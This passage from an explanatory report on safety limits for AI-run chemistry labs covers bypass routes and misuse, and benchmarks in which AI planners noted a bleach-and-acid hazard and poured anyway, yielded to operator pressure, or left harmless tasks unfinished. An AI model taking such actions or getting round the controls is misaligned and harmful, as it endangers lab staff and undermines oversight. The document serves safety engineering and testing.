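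In the *Safe-SDL* account, the system continues to further reactions and ends with a complex mixture, after which the laboratory adds NMR. In Liverpool, however, the error occurred in the last planned reaction, and the NMR instrument had been there from the start. If this is the same case, the practical lesson also changes, because the laboratory already had a second kind of sensor but the decision rule did not use it at the stage where it mattered. A safety review should therefore check which readings each decision uses, as well as which instruments the laboratory owns.

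The Liverpool mistake did no physical harm, but a similar one could. Suppose that on the invented bench the intended product is stable up to 120 °C, but an isomer starts to decompose at 80 °C. The planner sends a request to heat the batch to 85 °C. The domain check, the simulation and the barrier will all allow this if the record names the intended product, even if the batch is actually the isomer.

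A wider margin is little help here, as when a camera mistakes a closed glass door for an open one. The software could instead record the contents as "product or isomer" and allow only steps that are safe for both. It would then permit heating to 70 °C but refuse 85 °C until an NMR spectrum had ruled out the isomer. This works only for alternatives that a chemist can list in advance, and the Liverpool chemists did not expect the ring.

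Even a correct analysis identifies only what is in the sample. Christensen and colleagues point out that a sample must represent the whole mixture and must not keep reacting after the robot takes it. Otherwise, the software may record the reactor's contents incorrectly even if the analysis of the vial is accurate.

### Permitted steps that do harm in sequence

The list of approved combinations applies only to the reactor, so no check covers what mixes in the waste bottle. Suppose Monday's experiment ends with an acid wash, which the pump sends to the waste bottle. Tuesday's experiment uses bleach, and the pump sends what is left to the same bottle. The acid and bleach release chlorine, a toxic gas. Both transfers still count as successful transactions, because each time the system locked the reactor and the pump, checked that the reactor held an approved combination, and confirmed the weight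 that left it.

Forward invariance means that if every step keeps the system in its safe set, any series of such steps does too. So when permitted steps cause harm together, the fault is either a variable missing from the state or a limit missing from the safe set. Here the state was missing the contents of the waste bottle. The team can look for similar omissions by tracking each material until it leaves the building, not just the reactor.

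Checking materials in pairs, as the example rule in *Safe-SDL* does, can also miss a danger that builds up over several steps. For example, two liquids may react too slowly to be dangerous until a third is added that catalyzes the reaction. Before each addition, the software should look up the whole mixture that would result.

Some sequences do no harm themselves but use up what is needed for recovery. Suppose the planned response to an overheating reaction is to add 30 mL of cold solvent. The reactor's limit is 200 mL, so ordinary doses could fill it to 190 mL without breaking any rule, leaving room for only 10 mL of solvent. The safe set for ordinary dosing should therefore end at 170 mL. The reserved 30 mL serves the same purpose as the arm's stopping distance.

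The problem becomes harder when several laboratories share materials. *Safe-SDL* warns that operations at different sites can each be safe but create risks in combination, and calls for ways to verify incoming materials and shared protocols. For example, another laboratory might safely evaporate half the solvent from a reagent solution, then send it to the bench under its old label. Each millilitre could then raise the temperature by about 4 °C instead of 2 °C.

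### Commands and people outside the checks

The filter can correct only the commands that pass through it. Suppose a technician adds 10 mL of reagent with a hand pipette to finish a slow batch. The record still shows 8 mL of unreacted reagent, but the reactor holds 18 mL. At 60 °C, the software would allow another 7 mL, which would bring the true amount to 25 mL and the worst case to 110 °C. Scales under the reactor could detect the unexplained 10 g and stop further dosing, but they could not prevent the manual addition. A locked cover over the filling port might prevent it.

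Programs can bypass the checks too. A software lock on the pump stops only programs that check for the lock. A maintenance laptop connected directly to the pump can still start it, and so can a script that contains the pump's network address or an AI agent that can write and run its own code. The pump's controller should therefore reject any command that has not come through the filter, and the team should disable the pump's front-panel buttons during a run.

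The risk is greater when the planner and the equipment are in different places, because an intruder may be able to insert commands between them. According to *Safe-SDL*, Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote users, authenticates users, encrypts communications and checks commands against the definition of the authorised experiment. If someone steals a user's password, encryption does not help, but the command check can still reject a command that does not belong to the experiment.

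An intruder who can make the temperature reading 12 °C too low can cause the same overdose as a faulty probe without sending a command. A coolant switch wired directly to the inlet valve would still work if the coolant failed, because neither part is on the network, but it would not correct the false temperature.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Limits on heat, distance and volume are meant to prevent accidents. They do little to stop a person who wants to make something harmful, since that person also wants to keep the reaction under control. A carefully managed synthesis of a poison could meet every condition in the bench's domain.

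*Safe-SDL* proposes a list of permitted materials in the Safety Kernel to guard against misuse. Even if someone tricked the language model into planning a dangerous synthesis, the kernel would refuse ingredients that were not on the list. The preprint also describes ChemCrow, a language-model system with chemistry tools. ChemCrow checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals, including ingredients for weapons, and blocks prohibited ones.

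A list of banned substances does not block a harmful substance that nobody has added to it. A list of permitted ingredients is stricter because it excludes everything unlisted, but it covers only what goes into the reactor. Some harmful products can be made from ordinary ingredients, so approving each ingredient does not make the product acceptable. Neither list blocks a prohibited substance in a bottle labeled as a permitted one.

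Biology has a similar difficulty. *Safe-SDL*'s example domain for a moderate-containment laboratory requires the organism to belong to risk group 2 or lower. This rule is sensible for a known organism, but an experiment may change the properties that determined the organism's group.

A determined user could also split the work into requests that each look harmless, or send them to different laboratories. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that future safety frameworks will have to assess whole research programmes as well as individual experiments. For now, a laboratory worried about misuse needs to know who its users are and have a qualified person ask what they intend to make. It should also require a second person's agreement before anyone adds a material to the permitted list.

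### The case for a partial guarantee

The best argument for the guarantee, despite its many conditions, is that none of them requires the planner to be right. The planner could ask for all 75 mL at once, by mistake or because somebody had tampered with its instructions, and the limits would still hold the worst case to 90 °C if the other conditions were met. Without the limits, the worst case could be 210 °C. The laboratory could also replace its language model without having to prove the barrier's properties again.

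*Safe-SDL* treats the unreliability of language models as permanent and designs for it. For known physical hazards, this seems right even if the models become much better, because a more capable planner may make fewer dangerous requests but does not increase the reactor's cooling capacity.

The bench's guarantee also includes a list of its assumptions, whereas a language model trained to be careful comes with no complete list of the situations in which its caution will fail. The team can test many of these assumptions. It can measure the heat of reaction again, weigh the liquid that drips from a stopped pump or time the brakes. After an accident, investigators can start with the list of assumptions. Under the *Safe-SDL* protocol, a failed operation must remain aborted until somebody has acknowledged it and analysed the cause, so the planner cannot retry it before then.

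The preprint also assigns responsibility for each layer: scientists for the purpose of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and system integrators and equipment suppliers for the hardware. None of these roles clearly covers the contents of a bottle, so the team should name someone responsible for them.

A guarantee can do harm if people rely on it but forget its conditions. A chemist who hears that the reactor "cannot exceed 100 °C" may stop checking bottles, even though the calculation depends on their contents. The approval screen should therefore list any conditions that nobody has confirmed for the current batch. For example, a note such as "bottle refilled on Tuesday, contents not checked" should appear beside the worst-case temperature, which may be wrong if the bottle holds something unexpected.

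## Testing whether the limits work

A laboratory that relies on limits to keep its robots safe needs evidence that those limits work. Most published tests measure how often AI systems act dangerously when nothing limits them. These tests help show why a laboratory needs limits, but they can't show that a particular set of limits will prevent dangerous actions.

### Planners tested without limits

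*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models on laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions, some with pictures, and 404 written scenarios in which the models had to list hazards or predict consequences. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.6 percent. No model reached 70 percent on listing hazards. The models averaged 70 percent on the most common hazards but only 53 percent on ways of carrying out the operation improperly, which matter more for a robot's planner.

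GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked first at listing hazards, partly because it wrote longer lists, which were more likely to include the expected answers. When the researchers made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. Long lists are also a problem in practice, because a chemist who gets twenty warnings may overlook the important one.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on images from a real robot. Cameras on its head, torso and wrists recorded the scenes for 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The models had to identify the hazards and write a plan, but no robot carried out the plans. GPT-5.2 had the best safety score of the models, 53.7 out of 100, compared with 87.3 for trained people.

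That score averages ten measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the experts' list, so it doesn't mean that half of GPT-5.2's plans were unsafe. The results for the most dangerous tasks, in which the robot should stop or refuse, are easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in 33 percent of them, and people did so in 5.5 percent. The grading was lenient in places. GPT-4o graded the plans and gave its own an average of 78, although only 33 percent of them matched the experts' plans.

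A written plan can't show whether a robot will spill the liquid. *SafeLab*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses 64 simulated tasks to test the software that controls a robot's movements. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot stays safe until it reaches the goal. For five control systems, the safe success rate was more than 30 percentage points below the ordinary success rate in each of liquid handling, instrument operation and glassware rearrangement.

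The researchers also replayed 50 of the simulated movements on physical equipment, and the safety outcome matched the simulation in 43 of them (86 percent). The seven mismatches are more serious if the simulation wrongly labeled the movement safe, since that could lead to an accident, than if it wrongly labeled the movement unsafe, which wastes some time.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compares what models say a robot should do with what they do when they control one. Each of the eleven tasks, six of them in a laboratory, combines a harmless instruction with a scene that makes it dangerous. In one task, the day's run sheet calls for the robot to empty one bottle into another to make a buffer, but the laboratory's records show that one bottle holds bleach and the other hydrochloric acid. The models got the same information in every setting, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step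 control of a simulated arm. Across six models and 11,480 runs, the rate of dangerous actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent in the simulator.

| Source | What the AI systems did | Setting | Systems tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Answered questions and listed hazards | Text and pictures | 19 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | None above 70% at identifying hazards |
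| Sun and colleagues | Judged scenes and wrote plans | Images from a real robot, with no plans carried out | More than 30 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Best safety score 53.7, against 87.3 for people |
| *SafeLab* | Controlled a robot's movements | Simulation, with 50 physical replays | Five robot-control systems | Safe success more than 30 points below success |
| Alt | Advised or controlled a robot | Chat, images and a simulated arm | Six models from 2026 | Dangerous actions rose from 14% to 47% |

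None of these tests put an operational design domain, a barrier function or a transactional protocol between the AI system and the equipment, and none let an AI planner run a real laboratory.

### Newer models

Zhou and colleagues gave their exam to models that are now several generations old, so Alt's results are a better guide to current ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the dangerous action in at most 10 percent of hazardous runs in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 11 to 31 percent. The other three models were open-weight, so anyone can download them. In the simulator, they took the dangerous action in 80 to 90 percent of runs.

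One of the three, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a rate of 2 percent in chat, about as low as the GPT models, but 80 percent when it controlled the simulated arm. A laboratory that chose its planner by asking it safety questions in chat could easily have picked this model.

In 73 percent of the unsafe runs, the model flagged the hazard before it acted. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that bleach and hydrochloric acid would produce chlorine, decided to mention this in its final report, and then poured as the run sheet instructed. Most of the failures therefore don't fit the explanation in *Safe-SDL*, which attributes unsafe plans mainly to a poor grasp of physical causes. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour against the laboratory's records. On the invented bench, the list of approved combinations would be enough for this check.

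The safer models had weaknesses too. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot, it followed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 runs, but it gave in during another 54 after the operator insisted. The GPT models never gave in, but they left 20 and 28 percent of the harmless control tasks unfinished in the closed-loop settings, where a model acts one step at a time. Many of those failures involved harmless liquids that the robot was supposed to throw away, and some began with a movement that the simulated arm could not complete.

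Every hazardous run contained a hazard by design, so these percentages are not accident rates for a working laboratory. Because the 11,480 runs cover only eleven tasks, Alt treats the task rather than the run as the unit of evidence and regards the differences between individual models as tentative.

More capable robots aren't necessarily safer. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested general-purpose robot-control systems outside the laboratory. In one group, the success rate ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the safety rate stayed between 49 and 52 percent.

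### The evidence in Safe-SDL

*Safe-SDL* has a long section on validation, but little of it tests the framework. It begins with Zhou and colleagues' exam results and reports no new run of the exam. Those results support the premise that a laboratory should not rely on its planner alone. The preprint then offers case studies in chemistry, biology and materials science in support of its proposed remedy.

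The chemistry case is the most important. In it, the system refuses to add a catalyst because a simulation predicts a temperature of 300 °C. The preprint's account of chemical synthesis with UniLabOS calls this a "documented intervention", but none of the four case studies in *UniLabOS* contains such an event. The paper describes simulations that check for collisions, impossible movements, wrong volumes and breaches of protocol, but gives no example of a simulation that predicts a reaction's temperature.

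*Safe-SDL* describes the intervention in an eight-stage timeline, but gives no date, site, reaction, quantities or log. Its only source there is a review of laboratory risks, which supports the general point that slow addition prevents a runaway reaction. The preprint also discloses the use of AI image generators for conceptual diagrams and workflow illustrations. Without the underlying data, a reader can't treat the timeline's temperature curves as measurements.

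The event may still have happened. Several institutions contributed to both papers, and *Safe-SDL* thanks the UniLabOS team, so its authors may know of unpublished work. But neither paper provides a record that an outsider could check, so the event remains unverified. The *Safe-SDL* protocol requires a signed, unalterable log of every transaction. If the system was following that protocol, a log of this transaction should exist, and publishing it would do much to settle whether the event happened.

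Even a verified log would be evidence for only part of the framework, because the system rejected the command before anything moved and the real-time filter had nothing to correct. Nobody ran the original command, so the 300 °C figure is only a prediction. A calorimeter test on a small sample could have shown whether the simulation was right or had stopped a harmless experiment.

The other case studies are even weaker tests. The biology case describes air filters, decontamination routines and particle counters, but doesn't compare contamination rates with and without them. The materials case explains how to limit the energy in a process, but reports no trial. *Safe-SDL* describes its safety software as "amenable to formal verification", which means only that it could be verified.

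The evidence is better for some of the separate parts. Researchers have tested barrier filters on real robot arms, a limit on unreacted reagent in a real reactor, and the rule checker RABIT on deliberately introduced bugs. None of those experiments combined all three methods.

*LabGuard* (2026) comes closer to testing limits in a laboratory, but only in simulation. The system turns written safety rules into checks that run while the robot works, such as limits on pouring speed and on which materials may come into contact. The researchers compared the robot's success rate with and without these checks, and recorded how often the checks intervened. They warn that the results vary widely on long or safety-sensitive tasks, partly because they trained the robot on few demonstrations.

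*LabGuard*'s count of violations comes from the system's own safety layer. It can miss any hazard the layer has no rule for, which is the kind of failure a test should find. Tests should therefore use an independent check, such as a separate thermometer or a person reviewing video, to determine whether a run was safe.

### A test with deliberate faults

*Safe-SDL* proposes six measures for laboratories to track: incidents per hour of operation, safe operations flagged as unsafe, the delay before an intervention, the share of the intended work that the domain permits, the share of critical software that is formally verified, and the completeness of the logs. These are useful, but they omit the share of dangerous commands that the limits fail to stop. The incident rate is a poor substitute because a laboratory with a broken filter can go months without an incident if the planner never requests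 a dangerous dose.

To measure the misses, a team has to create faults on purpose. On the invented bench, it could request 30 mL of reagent at once, freeze the temperature reading, make the pump's record 3 mL too low, close the coolant tap or put the wrong label on a bottle. Water can replace the reagent, and an electric heater in the reactor can supply the heat the reaction would release. A sheet of soft plastic can replace the balance door. With these substitutes, the team can switch off its limits without risking a real accident.

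People who did not build the limits should choose at least some of the faults and keep them secret until the test. Otherwise, someone could tune the limits to those faults, as happened with RABIT. Testing different kinds of faults matters more than repeating the same one. A hundred oversized doses from the same starting conditions would show little more than a single one, and little about how the limits handle a frozen sensor.

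The team should also run each fault with different combinations of limits. Suppose it prepares 100 faults, each of which would breach a limit if nothing intervened, and gets these invented results:

| Limits switched on | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Domain check only | 30 |
| Simulation only | 25 |
| Filter only | 40 |
| Domain check and filter | 16 |
| All three | 15 |

If the three limits failed independently, only 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 3 percent, of the faults would get past all three. The actual figure is five times as high, which suggests that the limits share a weakness, such as a wrong label or a faulty probe. The simulation misses the fewest faults when used alone, but adding it to the other two limits stops only one more fault. The team would probably gain more from a second temperature probe than from a better simulation.

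A system that refused every command would stop all 100 faults, so the test also needs harmless commands. Alt paired each dangerous task with a version that has the same instruction but no hazard. The bench could do the same with a request for 15 mL at 60 °C. The system should accept the request if the reactor holds no unreacted reagent, because the worst case is then 90 °C, but refuse it if the reactor already holds 3 mL, which raises the worst case to 96 °C. A false refusal rate of 5 percent would cause about 570 needless interruptions in a run as long as AutoDNA's, which had 11,382 operations.

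*Safe-SDL* measures delay from the detection of a hazard to the start of the protective action. For the bench's coolant function, that would be the time between the flow switch opening and the relay cutting the current. But that leaves out the time the switch takes to respond and the valve takes to close, so the team should measure from when the coolant fails to when the reagent stops flowing. They should report the slowest result as well as the average, because the slowest one determines how much reagent can enter.

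Some test faults should lie outside the written domain, such as an unlisted reagent, a balance that someone has moved, or a simulated by-product that releases extra heat at 85 °C. The software should refuse the unlisted reagent, but it may not detect the by-product until the temperature rises. The test should then check whether the reactor reaches its safe holding state in time. The team should report results for these faults separately, since an average over all faults could hide a complete failure on unfamiliar ones.

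Finally, some of the tests should include the real planner and let it try again after a refusal. A fixed list of bad commands can't show whether the planner will split a forbidden dose into smaller ones or find another program that controls the pump.

### Levels of autonomy and clean records

*Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy. At Level 0, people do the work and the AI system only advises. At Level 1, a person approves each step, and at Level 2, the system runs experiments while a person watches continuously. At Level 3, the system works alone within a strict domain, with a person on standby. At Level 4, people only check it periodically. Level 5 is full independence, which *Safe-SDL* describes as currently out of reach.

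A system moves from Level 2 to Level 3 after enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds". If it later has an incident or breaks a limit, it drops back until the staff have found the cause and confirmed the correction. Basing promotion on evidence instead of a timetable is sensible, but a few hundred operations without an incident are weaker evidence than they may seem.

Suppose each run has the same probability p of an incident, independently of the others. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would make such a record only 5 percent likely:

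(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the risk of failure is about 1 percent per run. The true risk may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the risk per run | Incidents to expect in 11,382 runs at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 336 |
| 300 | 1% | 113 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 34 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11 |
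| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

A 1 percent risk may be acceptable if the incident is a few spilled drops of water, but it would be far too high for a runaway reaction. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an incident, or about 47,000 if one incident occurs.

At one operation a minute, a laboratory could complete 300 operations in five hours and 30,000 in three weeks. But operations in the same experiment are not independent. If 300 doses come from one bottle, the laboratory has tested the contents of only one bottle. Counting whole experiments would be safer, but if each takes two hours, one reactor would need almost seven years to complete 30,000.

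A record from Level 2 has another weakness, because a person was watching and could intervene. If a chemist closed a valve three times to prevent overheating, the log may show 300 operations and no incidents, although there would have been three incidents without the chemist. Before allowing a system to work alone, the team should count every such intervention as a failure.

Repeating a test until the system passes can also mislead. A system with a 1 percent risk of an incident per run has only a 5 percent chance of completing any particular series of 300 runs without one. But if the count restarts after each incident and the corrections do not help, the system will still eventually complete 300 in a row, after about 1,900 runs and 19 incidents on average. The team should therefore consider the whole history, leaving out earlier failures only if it has good evidence that it removed their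 cause.

The team can get stronger evidence much sooner by introducing faults deliberately. If it tries 300 varied faults and the limits stop them all, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 percent. If at most 1 percent of the planner's commands are dangerous, no more than about one command in 10,000 would be both dangerous and missed. This estimate holds only if the test faults resemble the real ones. For example, the limits could stop 300 oversized doses and still miss a mislabelled bottle every time.

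Neither kind of record covers changed conditions. A worn valve, a new solvent or an updated language model can make the old results irrelevant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate jumped from 2 to 80 percent, which shows how much can depend on how a laboratory connects a model to its equipment. A laboratory should therefore promote tasks individually rather than the whole system. It might let the arm carry closed vials at Level 3 while a chemist still approves every dose of a new reagent at Level 1. When someone replaces the planner or the pump, the affected tasks should return to a lower level until the team has repeated the fault tests.
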